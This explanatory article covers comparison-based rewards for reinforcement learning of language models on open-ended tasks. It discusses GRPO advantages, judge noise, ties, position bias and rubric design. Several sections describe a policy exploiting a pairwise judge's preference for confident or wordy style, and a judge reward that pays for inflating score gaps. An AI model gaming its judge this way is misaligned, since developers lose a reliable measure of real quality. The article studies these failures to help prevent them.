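# Pairwise and tournament comparison rewards in reinforcement learning for open-ended tasks

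## How a model learns from comparisons among its own answers

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model answers a prompt, some procedure grades the answer, and an update to the model's parameters makes answers with high grades more likely and answers with low grades less likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can grade answers by checking the final number or running the code. A short story, a chat reply or a research report has no answer key, so developers usually have a second language model, the judge, grade it. They can ask the judge to score each answer out of ten, or they can ask it which of two answers to the same prompt is better and turn the wins and losses into grades. A grade based on these comparisons is called a pairwise reward, or a tournament reward if the comparisons are organized as a league or a knockout bracket. Researchers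 call the model being trained the policy and its answers responses.

### One training step

Most recent work on comparison rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls GRPO and its close relatives the default way to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning.

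Take the prompt "write a short story about a lighthouse". The policy writes N stories for it, with enough randomness in the choice of words that the stories differ, and these N responses form a group. DeepSeek used groups of 64 for mathematics; Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, used eight for long research reports. Four will do for an example. Call the stories W, X, Y and Z, and suppose the judge marks them 8, 7, 7 and 6. The group mean is 7 and the standard deviation about 0.71. GRPO converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, the number that sets how strongly training will make that response more or less likely:

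$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

Story W gets +1.41 and Z gets −1.41, while X and Y score exactly the mean and get zero. The update raises the probability of every token in W (a token is a word or a piece of one) and lowers it for every token in Z. All tokens in a response share the same advantage, so a clumsy paragraph in W also becomes more likely, and only repetition over many groups can separate the good sentences from the bad. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, the algorithm stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once the change passes a set limit, and a penalty term discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

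PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm and long the usual choice, trains a value model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and compares each response's reward with that prediction. GRPO compares it with the group's mean reward instead, so it needs no value model. Gao and colleagues give the classical justification for subtracting an average: when each response's reward depends on that response alone, subtracting the average reward of the other responses makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value.

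The advantages also depend only on differences within the group. They would be the same if the judge had been three marks harsher and given 5, 4, 4 and 3, or had scored out of a hundred and given 80, 70, 70 and 60. The update therefore does not reflect whether the policy writes good lighthouse stories in general. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the GRPO advantage as entirely about the value of a response relative to its peers for the same prompt, and gives this as the reason people often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than earlier methods.

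This causes problems when the scores are equal or nearly equal. If all four stories get a 7, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If they get 7.01, 7.00, 7.00 and 6.99, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gaps, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, exactly as before. A difference of a hundredth of a mark, which may be only noise in the judge's scoring, then changes the policy as much as a full mark did.

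### Scores and comparisons

An absolute score is a grade that the judge gives to one response seen alone. The judge has to place the story on a scale and apply that scale consistently from one call to the next, without seeing the other three stories. GRPO then discards the overall level of the scores and uses only the differences between them. In a pairwise comparison, the judge assesses the difference directly by reading two stories, W and X, and choosing the better one. The basic case for comparisons therefore rests on the algorithm as much as on the judge. Yang and colleagues say that a reward used in GRPO must reliably separate the responses to one prompt, as well as look plausible as a standalone score.

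Suppose the judge now compares every story with every other (a round-robin). W beats all three rivals, X beats Y and Z, and Y beats Z. A response's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins, which is 1 for W, 2/3 for X, 1/3 for Y and 0 for Z. Using these win rates in the formula instead of the marks gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. X and Y had tied on 7, but training now pushes the model toward X and away from Y.

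This is a gain if X really is a little better than Y, because the comparison recovers a difference that the marks had rounded off. But if the judge cannot tell them apart and picks one only because it has to name a winner, the policy learns from a random choice, with a signal nearly a third as strong as the one for the best story. Win rates also count a narrow win as much as a wide one, so the margin by which W beats Z shows up only in the number of victories. A full round-robin also takes more judgments, since a group of eight needs 28 comparisons but only eight absolute scores.

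Unlike an ordinary reward, a story's win rate depends on the other stories in its group. Every win for one story is a loss for another, so the win rates in a group always average one half, whether the stories are all excellent or all poor. Gao and colleagues show that the classical argument for subtracting the mean no longer applies when a reward depends on the rest of the group, and that the subtraction can then change what the policy learns. Subtracting the mean does little harm when the reward consists only of win rates, because their mean is constant, but mixtures of win rates with other rewards need more care.

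### From wins to strengths

Comparisons produce verdicts, and training needs numbers. The oldest bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. It gives each response a strength $s$ and derives the chance of winning from the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

If story W has strength 2 and story X has strength 1, W should win about 73% of the time. The figure is 88% for a gap of two and 50% for no gap. Elo chess ratings work the same way. To fit the model, one starts with a record of which story won each comparison and searches for the strengths that make that record most probable.

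Strengths of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, so the comparisons determine only the differences between strengths. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so adding the same amount to every strength does not affect it. *DeepSeekMath* notes that GRPO suits reward models because developers usually train them on comparisons between answers to the same question, and GRPO uses the resulting scores only to compare answers to the same question. Giving each answer a single strength also assumes that a single ranking exists. If W tends to beat X, X tends to beat Y, and Y tends to beat W, no three strengths can reproduce the pattern.

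### How the comparisons moved into the group

Deep reinforcement learning first used comparisons to train a model that gives scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which they preferred. In some domains people found this easier than assigning a number. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and a full experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. But the learning agent needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch, so the researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula and used it to score everything else. Because the zero point was arbitrary, they rescaled the model's outputs to an average of zero. The design carried over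 to language models, where a scalar reward model takes one response and outputs one number, so the policy still receives absolute scores even though people made comparisons.

Two papers then removed the scalar score. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) trained a preference model that takes two responses together and outputs the probability that a person would prefer the first. At each step, the current policy generates one response and an opponent generates the other. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the policy from before training. The preference model's output is the reward. Munos and colleagues chose this approach partly because a preference model can represent cyclic preferences, which a scalar reward model cannot, and partly because a scalar model's scores shift with the collection of responses used to train it,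 since each score is implicitly a comparison with that collection. They tested the method on text summarisation.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, came closer to the present form. They had one policy make several attempts, compared the attempts using a preference function, and rewarded each attempt by its share of wins. Both papers ground their methods in game theory and aim for an equilibrium between competing policies. However, Swamy and colleagues ran their experiments on control tasks such as simulated walking, where they could compare each new attempt with a stored queue of recent ones, typically 10 to 100. They pointed out that this doesn't work for language models, because answers to different prompts can't be compared with each other. A language model would have to produce at least two responses to every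 prompt, which they considered a computational drawback. GRPO, which appeared a month later, already samples a group of responses for every prompt, so they can be compared with each other without generating more.

More than a year passed before anyone combined the two ideas. In the meantime, *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) rewarded each response with its probability of beating a fixed reference answer. It averaged the judge's verdicts over both orders of presentation, so that a response identical to the reference scores exactly one half. The paper argued that using a win probability also gives the policy little reason to keep adding more of whatever the judge favors. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of four in strength already means a 98% chance of winning, and increasing the lead to six adds less than two percentage points. But the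 training used PPO, which requires a value model, and this caused a problem. If the value model read the reference answer, its predictions relied on information that the policy lacked while writing, but without the reference it could not estimate the chance of beating that answer. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no value model.

For creative writing, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, replaced the outside reference with a response picked at random from the group and compared the others with it. A response that beat this temporary anchor got an advantage of +1, and any other got −1. Their judge was a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before the verdict. It stated criteria for the piece at hand, wrote a critique, and scored each of the two texts from 0 to 10. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, used the full round-robin and put win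 rates directly into the GRPO formula, as in the lighthouse example. They studied image generation, so the paper supports the arithmetic better than it supports any claim about prose. They used win rates to avoid inflating tiny score gaps, a problem they blamed for runs in which the scores kept rising while the pictures turned unnaturally dark.

In 2026 researchers began applying the method to longer tasks. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to train agents that plan trips or carry out research. These agents' responses include reasoning steps and tool calls as well as the final answer, and a full round-robin takes a great deal of computation. They compared five tournament formats to find one that needed less. Yang and colleagues ran repeated small tournaments among research reports and added up the points. *RankBuffer* (2026) keeps some already judged responses to each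 prompt as references for judging later ones. By October, *MatrixReward* (2026) was using round-robin win rates, ranks and knockout tournaments as baselines, the established methods against which a new one is compared.

### The choices in a training run

These methods share one idea but differ in most other respects. Anyone building or auditing such a run first needs to find out whether comparisons are necessary, since absolute scores take less compute and may still separate the responses well enough. They then need to know what criteria the judge uses, whether it picks a winner or scores both texts, and whether it sees each pair in both orders, as in ArenaRL, to cancel any preference for the text that comes first. They also need to know which responses are compared with each other. With eight responses, a round-robin takes 28 comparisons. Using one response as an anchor takes only seven,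 but the other responses are never compared directly with each other.

The builder still has to convert the comparison results into advantages, with options ranging from Writing-Zero's plain +1 and −1 to normalised win rates or ranks. The builder must also decide how to handle cycles. If story A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each has a win rate of one half, so every advantage is zero and the judge's three comparisons provide no training signal. Progress has to be measured some other way, because the average reward stays at one half even if the model improves. Yang and colleagues used the training reward only to check that its computation was working normally, and used a separate benchmark to measure whether the reports were improving.

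## Deciding whether absolute scores still separate the answers

Scoring each answer on its own takes less compute than comparing answers, and it often works early in a training run. A weak agent asked to plan a weekend trip may break the budget in one plan, forget the hotel in another and meet every request in a third, and almost any judge will give those plans very different scores. As training makes bad plans rare, the plans in a group become competent and similar, and their scores cluster. Zhang and colleagues describe groups whose scores all fall within a band such as 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. The plans still differ, but their scores differ only by hundredths, and the judge's score for the same plan can vary by several hundredths from one call to the next.

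### How judge noise becomes a full-sized advantage

Suppose a judge scores four such plans 0.82, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.85. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of −1.41, 0, +1.41 and 0. The judge then scores the same plans again as 0.87, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.86. No score has moved by more than 0.05, yet the advantages are now +1.26, −0.63, −1.26 and +0.63. Training would discourage the first plan after the first scoring but encourage it after the second.

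Zhang and colleagues measured the judge's noise for an example query from their training. They took the spread of scores across the group in a single round, scored every response again over many rounds, and found that the noise was about as large as the spread. The spread in a single round already includes the noise, so the real differences in quality are smaller than this comparison may suggest. If quality varies across the group with standard deviation $q$ and the judge's noise has standard deviation $n$, single scores vary with standard deviation $\sqrt{q^2+n^2}$. Real differences as large as the noise would therefore produce a spread 1.41 times the noise, and a spread exactly equal to the noise would mean that quality did not vary at all. This one query shows that training can reach this state, but not how often it does.

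Wang and colleagues expressed the problem for images with a formula in which the update is multiplied by $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. This factor grows as the scores get closer together, but taken alone it overstates the problem, because the scores' distances from the mean shrink along with $\sigma_r$. The squared advantages in a group average one however close the scores are, so the updates do not explode, but near-identical images get as much weight as clearly different ones.

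Wang and colleagues rejected shrinking or clipping the advantages because a smaller step still goes in the wrong direction. In their runs, images consistently drifted toward oversaturated colors under one reward model and toward darkness under another. A steady bias like this adds up over many groups, whereas random noise changes direction from group to group, so it mostly cancels and only slows training. Bunched scores make training vulnerable to both, because when the real differences between answers are small, anything else that affects the score can decide the ranking.

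Comparisons do not remove this amplification, because win rates ignore how narrow each win was. They are worth using only if the judge orders close answers more accurately when comparing them side by side, which depends on the judge and the task.

### Scores that tie

A judge can also fail to rank the answers in a group because it rounds its scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied picking the best of several answers to a prompt, without any training. The judge, GPT-5, could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. About two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, and on 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the top score. Picking the highest-scoring of four answers, with ties broken at random, gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would give.

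The usual check, correlating a judge's scores with reference labels across all prompts, would not have revealed this. Across 5,000 prompts the correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but within a prompt it was only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores, and the scores and labels tended to be higher for the same prompts. GRPO removes this between-prompt variation when it subtracts the group mean.

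A stronger judge can give less accurate absolute scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges, Flash-Lite and the stronger Flash, on written descriptions of a simulated lander's flights. Flash ranked the flights 1.4 percentage points more accurately than Flash-Lite but scored them 1.8 percentage points less accurately. Its scores clustered at the extremes, with 731 descriptions receiving a 9 and 274 a 0. As a result, its scores tied on half of the pairs it was meant to separate, while its rankings tied in only 2.7% of cases.

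Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also reports compression in a large production run, the training of an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. When the company tried absolute scores for open-ended conversation, the scores in each group spanned about a quarter of the reward range. They may still have been useful, since GRPO would stretch that quarter back to full size. The compression becomes a problem if the noise has not shrunk in the same proportion.

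Reflection also tried using the strength of the judge's preference, measured from its output probabilities, as the reward. This had the opposite problem, because the reward was close to its maximum even when the two answers hardly differed. The company settled on having the judge compare each answer with a fixed outside answer and give one of five verdicts, from strongly disfavored to strongly favored.

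### What repeated scoring buys

If random noise is the main trouble, there is a remedy that involves no comparisons at all: score each response several times and take the average. A simple model shows what to expect. Let quality and noise both follow bell curves, with standard deviations $q$ and $n$, and let the judge's errors be independent from call to call. When $q$ and $n$ are equal, a single score has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, with quality. The chance that the average of $k$ scores puts a random pair of responses in the right order is

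$$P(\text{correct order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{k}\,\frac{q}{n}\right)$$

When the spread equals the noise, this gives 75% with one score per answer. Averaging four scores per answer halves the noise and raises the figure to about 85%.

| Spread of quality compared with noise | 1 score | 2 scores | 4 scores | 8 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 85% | 89% | 92% | 94% |
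| Equal | 75% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| Half as large | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% |

As the policy's answers converge, the judge needs four times as many repeated scores to stay equally accurate each time the spread of quality halves.

The model also overstates the benefit of repeated scoring, because it assumes that all errors are random. If a judge favors long answers on every call, averaging its scores won't remove that bias. Landesberg's results suggest that such errors matter. In a pilot with 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

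A version with fewer calls got most of that gain. It scored each answer once and stopped if the leader was at least 0.10 ahead on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it scored the top two again, with at most three scores per answer. In a simulation on the same data, accuracy reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20. GRPO needs the order of the whole group, not just the winner, so a training run would have to spread the extra calls across more of the answers.

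### Comparing the two at equal cost

Repeated scoring is the fair baseline for pairwise comparison, because a full round-robin also gains accuracy from extra judging. For a group of eight, the 28 comparisons read two responses each, which makes 56 readings. The same amount of reading allows seven absolute scores per response, and in the model above, with equal spread and noise, seven scores order about 88% of pairs correctly. If the judge writes long reasoning, the number of calls may matter more than the amount of reading, and 28 calls allow three or four scores per response, which order roughly 84% of pairs correctly. The round-robin also pools judgments, since each win rate combines seven verdicts and can be more reliable than any one of them. A fair test therefore compares the accuracy of the final order that each method produces with the same amount of judging.

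None of the training studies discussed so far ran this test. In ArenaRL, the judge that gave absolute scores saw only the final answer, while the judge that compared answers also saw the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The difference between the trained agents therefore reflects what the judge read as well as whether it scored or compared the answers.

Yang and colleagues kept the policy, training data, judge model and number of training steps the same and changed only how they turned the judge's feedback into a reward. But they did not average repeated scores for the absolute baselines, so the round-robin rewards used more judgments. On a benchmark of research reports, the untrained model scored 32.1. After one pass through the training data, the model trained on round-robin win rates scored 46.3, and the best model trained on absolute scores scored 42.8. After the second pass, the model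 trained on a single overall score per report had fallen back to 32.1.

However, one method based on absolute scores, GDPO, caught up with the round-robin after the second pass, reaching 50.7 against 50.6. GDPO normalizes the scores for each criterion separately before combining them, so scores that seemed useless as a single number still held usable information. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which should keep small gaps from being inflated. It held at 37.4 with a single overall score, where ordinary GRPO collapsed, but with scores for separate criteria it did worse than ordinary GRPO, at 37.5 against 41.2. Differences of a few points deserve little weight, since neighboring settings of the group's own tournament method sometimes differed by seven points.

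Landesberg measured how much ties hurt, though only for picking answers. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison looked far better than scoring. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the available improvement that the judge captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the scores had tied but the reference labels differed, direct comparison nearly always produced a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

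The result reversed in a stricter test, in which the judge had to find the best of four answers and Landesberg counted every token. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, one absolute score per answer captured 26.2% of the available improvement, while a full round-robin of comparisons captured 12.3% and used 2.4 times as many tokens. With GPT-5, absolute scores captured 79.8% and the round-robin 68.6%. Limiting the comparisons to the number of tokens the scores used raised their share to 14.5% with GPT-4.1-mini and 73.2% with GPT-5, both still below the absolute scores.

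These samples were small, with 100 prompts for the first judge and 40 for the second. A subset of the comparisons also did better than the full set, which suggests that chance affected the results. GPT-5's scores captured four fifths of the improvement here, compared with only about a fifth in the main study, so there was little score compression in this sample for comparisons to correct. The test does show that a round-robin can cost twice as much as single scores and still order the answers worse.

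### Comparisons and irrelevant features

The strongest evidence against comparisons concerns errors that repeat, whereas the argument so far has treated a judge's errors as random. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how judges respond to changes in an answer that should not matter. They had a language model rewrite answers to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, and told it to keep the facts unchanged, even wrong ones. Four open models served as judges, two with 3 billion parameters and two with 70 billion or more. In the pairwise format, each judge saw both orders and could declare a tie. In the absolute format, it scored each answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one.

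One experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chat models. The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing one. The judge now preferred the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the two directly and in about 9% when it scored them separately. The result barely depended on the feature changed in the rewrite or the size of the judge.

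A low rate of reversals doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, because a judge that gives every answer a 7 never reverses anything. A reversal can also be right, since an answer to an open question may really improve when its tone does. A second experiment addressed both problems by using formatting instructions that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. When two answers followed all the instructions and differed only in style, the absolute scores correctly tied 85% to 93% of the time, while the pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases. The researchers then made an answer that broke one, two or three instructions sound more assertive and compared it with a fully compliant one. The pairwise judges became much less accurate, especially when the answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of the absolute scores held steady.

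Jeong, Park and colleagues, in *The Comparative Trap*, also found that direct comparison strengthens a judge's preference for wordiness and an authoritative tone. A plausible reason is that style is the most visible difference between two answers that are nearly equal on the stated criterion.

This bias matters more in training than the same amount of random noise would. When a policy samples eight answers, some will sound more confident than others, and if confident answers win comparisons, each update makes the policy more likely to sound confident. Repeating the comparisons reduces random noise but not the bias. Tripathi and colleagues demonstrated a mild form of this exploit without any training. When they made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chat models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons and moved less in one based on scores.

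It is less certain how far the finding applies to other settings. The judges were open models from 2024, and the researchers read each verdict from the probabilities of the answer tokens. The judges therefore wrote no reasoning before deciding, unlike the generative reward models in many recent training runs. The criterion in the controlled experiment was also unusually easy to separate from style. In a short story, tone and rhythm are part of what the judge should assess, so a format that ignores them would be useless.

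### Forced choices between near-equal answers

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how consistent LLM judges are across repeated trials. The study took 29 tasks, each with two good answers, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare each pair 50 times and score each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, but the rate was only 2.9% on 14 of the tasks and 23.6% on the other 15. Writing, coding and reasoning tasks were among the least stable. Some of the instability may come from position bias, since the order of the answers varied between trials.

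The judges often picked a winner even when they had given the two answers nearly the same score. The average gap was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, smaller than the noise in a single score, which was about 0.6 points. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose can make its preference look more certain than it is.

With noise of 0.6 points, scoring each answer once would put a pair with the average gap in its long-run order only about three times in five for one judge and two times in three for the other. A single comparison matched the judge's 50-vote majority 86.6% of the time, so the judges were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. They may have noticed real differences that the scores missed, or followed a fixed preference of the kind Tripathi and colleagues found. Repeating the judgments cannot show which explanation is right, and the study had no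 human judgments of the same answers.

Adding more votes per pair has diminishing returns. Three votes matched the 50-vote majority 90% of the time, and 11 matched it 95% of the time. On the unstable tasks, it took 15 votes to reach 90%. At three votes per pair, a round-robin among eight responses needs 84 votes.

### Testing a judge before switching

Before choosing between absolute scores and pairwise comparisons, a developer can largely determine whether a particular judge's absolute scores still separate the answers. The test should use groups of answers sampled from the current policy, because easy contrasts make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the data, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling good answers apart.

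The developer takes perhaps a hundred groups and scores every response five times with the prompt and settings used in training. The developer then estimates the noise from the variation among each response's five scores, and the spread from the variation among the average scores within a group, after subtracting the noise that remains in those averages. Suppose the noise variance is 0.36 and the averages within a group have a variance of 0.25. Averaging five scores reduces the noise variance to a fifth, about 0.07, so the variance due to lasting differences between the responses is 0.18. The standard deviations are then 0.42 for those differences and 0.60 for the noise. By the formula above, a single score would put about 70% of pairs in the right order, and an average of five about 82%.

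These are upper estimates, because score differences that persist across repeated calls reflect the judge's consistent biases as well as the quality of the answers. If the judge runs with its randomness switched off, repeated calls will also miss errors that a small change in the prompt would expose. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases in Yagubyan's study, so rescoring a few times with different wording is worthwhile. The share of tied pairs belongs in the same table, since a judge that gives every answer an 8 shows no noise but doesn't separate the answers either.

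The remaining check requires people to rank responses from the same groups. The developer then counts how often each format agrees with their rankings, counting a tie as half an agreement. The test should include single scores, averaged scores and comparisons, with the last two using the same amount of compute. With 400 pairs, an agreement rate near 75% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, or somewhat more if many pairs come from the same group.

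Whether people rate or rank responses can change which training format looks better. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2024) found that models trained on rankings beat models trained on ratings when the evaluation used comparisons, but not when it used ratings. In at least some cases, annotators gave denser answers higher ratings but preferred the more accurate answer in a direct comparison. Having people both rate and rank some of the responses helps avoid choosing a format only because it matches the evaluation. Closer agreement with people also does not guarantee better training. In *Writing-Zero*, a less accurate judge trained the better policy.

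The last step of the test is a small version of Tripathi and colleagues' experiment. The developer rewrites some losing responses to sound more confident or run longer, without improving them, and counts how often this changes the verdict in each format. If the noise is well below the spread and ties are rare, single scores are enough. If noise is the main problem, averaging may be enough, and rescoring only the close cases saves compute. Comparisons are worth using when they agree with people more often than averaged scores do for the same compute, and the rewritten responses still lose. A pass early in training doesn't guarantee a pass later. If the spread starts equal to the noise and then halves, the accuracy of a single score drops from 75% to 65% even though the judge hasn't changed.

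## Setting up the pairwise judge and controlling for answer order

The prompt for a pairwise judge contains the task, two responses and some criteria, all of which affect which response wins. The order of the responses often affects the result too, although it has nothing to do with their quality.

### What the judge reads

To compare two short stories, the judge needs little more than the prompt and the texts, but agents are harder to judge by their final answers. Two travel plans can look equally good even if one agent looked up the train times and the other invented them, and the difference shows only in the tool calls. In ArenaRL, Zhang and colleagues showed the judge these intermediate steps. Such records can be many times longer than the answer, and the judge has to read two of them. A judge that reads the reasoning can also reward an agent for sounding careful. The developer has to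 decide whether the process matters in itself or only as evidence about the answer.

Another choice is how many responses to put in the prompt. For Writing-Zero, Jia and colleagues adapted a method that can score several responses at once, but restricted it to two. They found that this made the judge easier to train and more accurate, because there were no other responses to interfere with the comparison.

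### Criteria fixed in advance or written for the pair

The simplest rubric uses the same criteria for every prompt. It is easy to audit, but criteria general enough for both a eulogy and an advertisement give the judge little guidance on either. Writing-Zero's prompt lists four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness) and has the judge add criteria specific to the case, weight them all and then score both texts.

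A separate model can also write the rubric. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built Rubric-ARM, in which one model writes criteria from the prompt alone and a second model applies them. When a prompt asked for two enthusiastic paragraphs about a piece of software, the hard rules included the paragraph count and two required keywords, and the softer principles included vivid language. The judge first picks the most important rule it can check objectively, then checks both responses against every criterion before naming a winner. The two models train in turns. The judge learns to match recorded preferences using the current rubrics, and the rubric writer learns to produce rubrics that lead the judge to the right answer.

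Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have the judge write the rubric after it has seen both responses. Their system, OpenRS, comes from largely the same Alibaba group as Writing-Zero, but it leaves the judge model untrained and puts all the guidance into text. The judge first lists the differences between the two responses. Following a general guideline, it turns these differences into weighted criteria and gives a verdict on each one, from −2 (the first response is much worse) to +2 (much better). A program outside the judge then combines the verdicts $v_k$ using the weights $w_k$:

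$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose the judge compares two lighthouse stories on ending, narrative voice and length, and gives these criteria weights of 50, 30 and 20. If the first story has a somewhat better ending (+1), a much weaker voice (−2) and an equally suitable length (0), the result is (50 − 60)/100, or −0.1, and the second story wins narrowly. Anyone auditing the run can see from the weights and scores that voice decided the result.

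The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and measured how often the judge still agreed with the benchmarks' labels.

| How the judge works | RewardBench v2 | PPE Preference, Chinese part |
|---|---|---|
| Lists differences, then writes criteria | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| Sees both responses but skips the list of differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Uses criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
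| Scores each response separately | 86.1 | 76.2 |

When the criteria were written from the prompt alone, the judge did no better than when it scored each response separately, so the benefit of comparing in this test came from basing the criteria on the comparison. The wording of the general guideline mattered about as much. Experts wrote a first draft, a model proposed additions, deletions and changes, and the researchers kept the versions that agreed best with about 2,000 human-labeled pairs. Using the first draft instead lowered the two results to 85.4 and 74.6.

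The researchers acknowledge that a judge that writes the rubric after reading both texts may already lean toward one and choose criteria that justify its choice. This problem is worse when the responses are nearly equal, because the few differences between them may be matters of style. The criteria also change from pair to pair within a group, so a story may win one comparison on its ending and lose the next on voice, which makes cycles more likely.

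Jia and colleagues also used OpenRS to train a policy, with the same starting model and training data for each reward. The policy averaged 68.4 over five benchmarks with a scalar reward model, 69.4 when OpenRS scored responses separately and 71.3 when it compared them. Nearly three quarters of the gain from comparisons over the scalar model came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades writing. The score there rose from 43.8 to 54.4. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, comparisons did slightly worse than scalar rewards (81.2 against 82.2). These results favor comparisons overall, but they come from only one starting model.

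### A winner or two scores

Rubric-ARM's judge has to name a winner and cannot declare a tie. OpenRS produces a graded preference, and Writing-Zero's judge gives each text a score between 0 and 10, with decimals allowed. Each of these paired scores depends on the other text, so it isn't an absolute measure of quality. The same story might get 7.5 beside a weak rival and 6 beside a strong one, so its average score would partly reflect how strong its rivals were. Writing-Zero avoids this problem by using only which score is higher.

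The judge's accuracy also depends on what it has to write before deciding. Xu and colleagues trained Rubric-ARM with an extra reward for addressing every criterion before the judge chose. Without this reward, average accuracy fell from 74.8 to 72.6. The largest drop, from 41.9 to 25.6, was on a test of precise instruction following, where skipping one criterion can easily reverse the result.

### How Writing-Zero trained its judge

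Jia and colleagues began with about 200,000 in-house preference pairs, 30,000 of which involved writing. They rescored the writing pairs with a scalar reward model trained on the full set and kept about 10,000 in which the preferred text scored high and led by a wide margin. This probably removed many labeling mistakes, but it also removed the close pairs, which make up most of what the judge compares when it grades a policy's own responses.

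The researchers next taught the base model, Qwen3-32B-Base, what a judgment looks like. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 of the pairs in both orders. Claude scored the first text higher about 60% of the time. Every text appeared once in each position, so a judge without position bias would have done so half the time. The researchers kept a pair only if Claude agreed with the recorded preference in both orders. They then trained the base model for one pass on the remaining 500 pairs, which made 1,000 worked examples counting both orders.

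Reinforcement learning followed. The judge wrote several judgments of each pair, and a simple rule graded them. A judgment earned +1 if the preferred text got the higher score, −1 if it got the lower one and 0 for a tie. A second reward checked that both scores lay between 0 and 10. If the preferred text led by less than two points, the judge received only part of the first reward:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{preferred}} - S_{\text{rejected}}}{2}$$

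A correct verdict with scores of 8 and 7.5 received a reward of 0.25, while a wrong verdict lost a full point no matter how close the scores were. The researchers wanted to make the judge more sensitive to small differences.

The rule also rewards the judge for inflating the gap between scores. If the judge has a 60% chance of being right about a pair, a half-point lead has an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.25, while a two-point lead has one of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. The judge gets the most reward by giving a wide lead even when it is likely to be wrong fairly often, so the size of the lead stops indicating its confidence. This does no harm in Writing-Zero, which ignores the size of the lead, but it would distort the reward in a run that used the score gap.

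Capping the reward at two points can discourage extreme scores. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an image judge with a reward that kept growing as the gap between the two scores widened. The scores drifted toward the ends of the scale, so they switched to a reward that stays the same for any gap beyond a set margin.

After learning from the worked examples, Writing-Zero's judge favored the second text, the opposite of Claude's tendency, even though the examples contained both orders equally. Reinforcement learning brought the first text's share of wins close to half, but the share still varied from batch to batch. The researchers reduced this variation by reweighting correct verdicts. If the judge picked the first text in 60 out of 100 cases, correct verdicts for the first text were weighted by 0.8 (40/50) and correct verdicts for the second by 1.2 (60/50).

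A judge can choose the first and second positions equally often and still be influenced by order. For example, it could choose whichever text comes first for half the pairs and whichever comes second for the other half. Swapping the texts would then reverse every verdict. Detecting this requires judging the same pairs in both orders.

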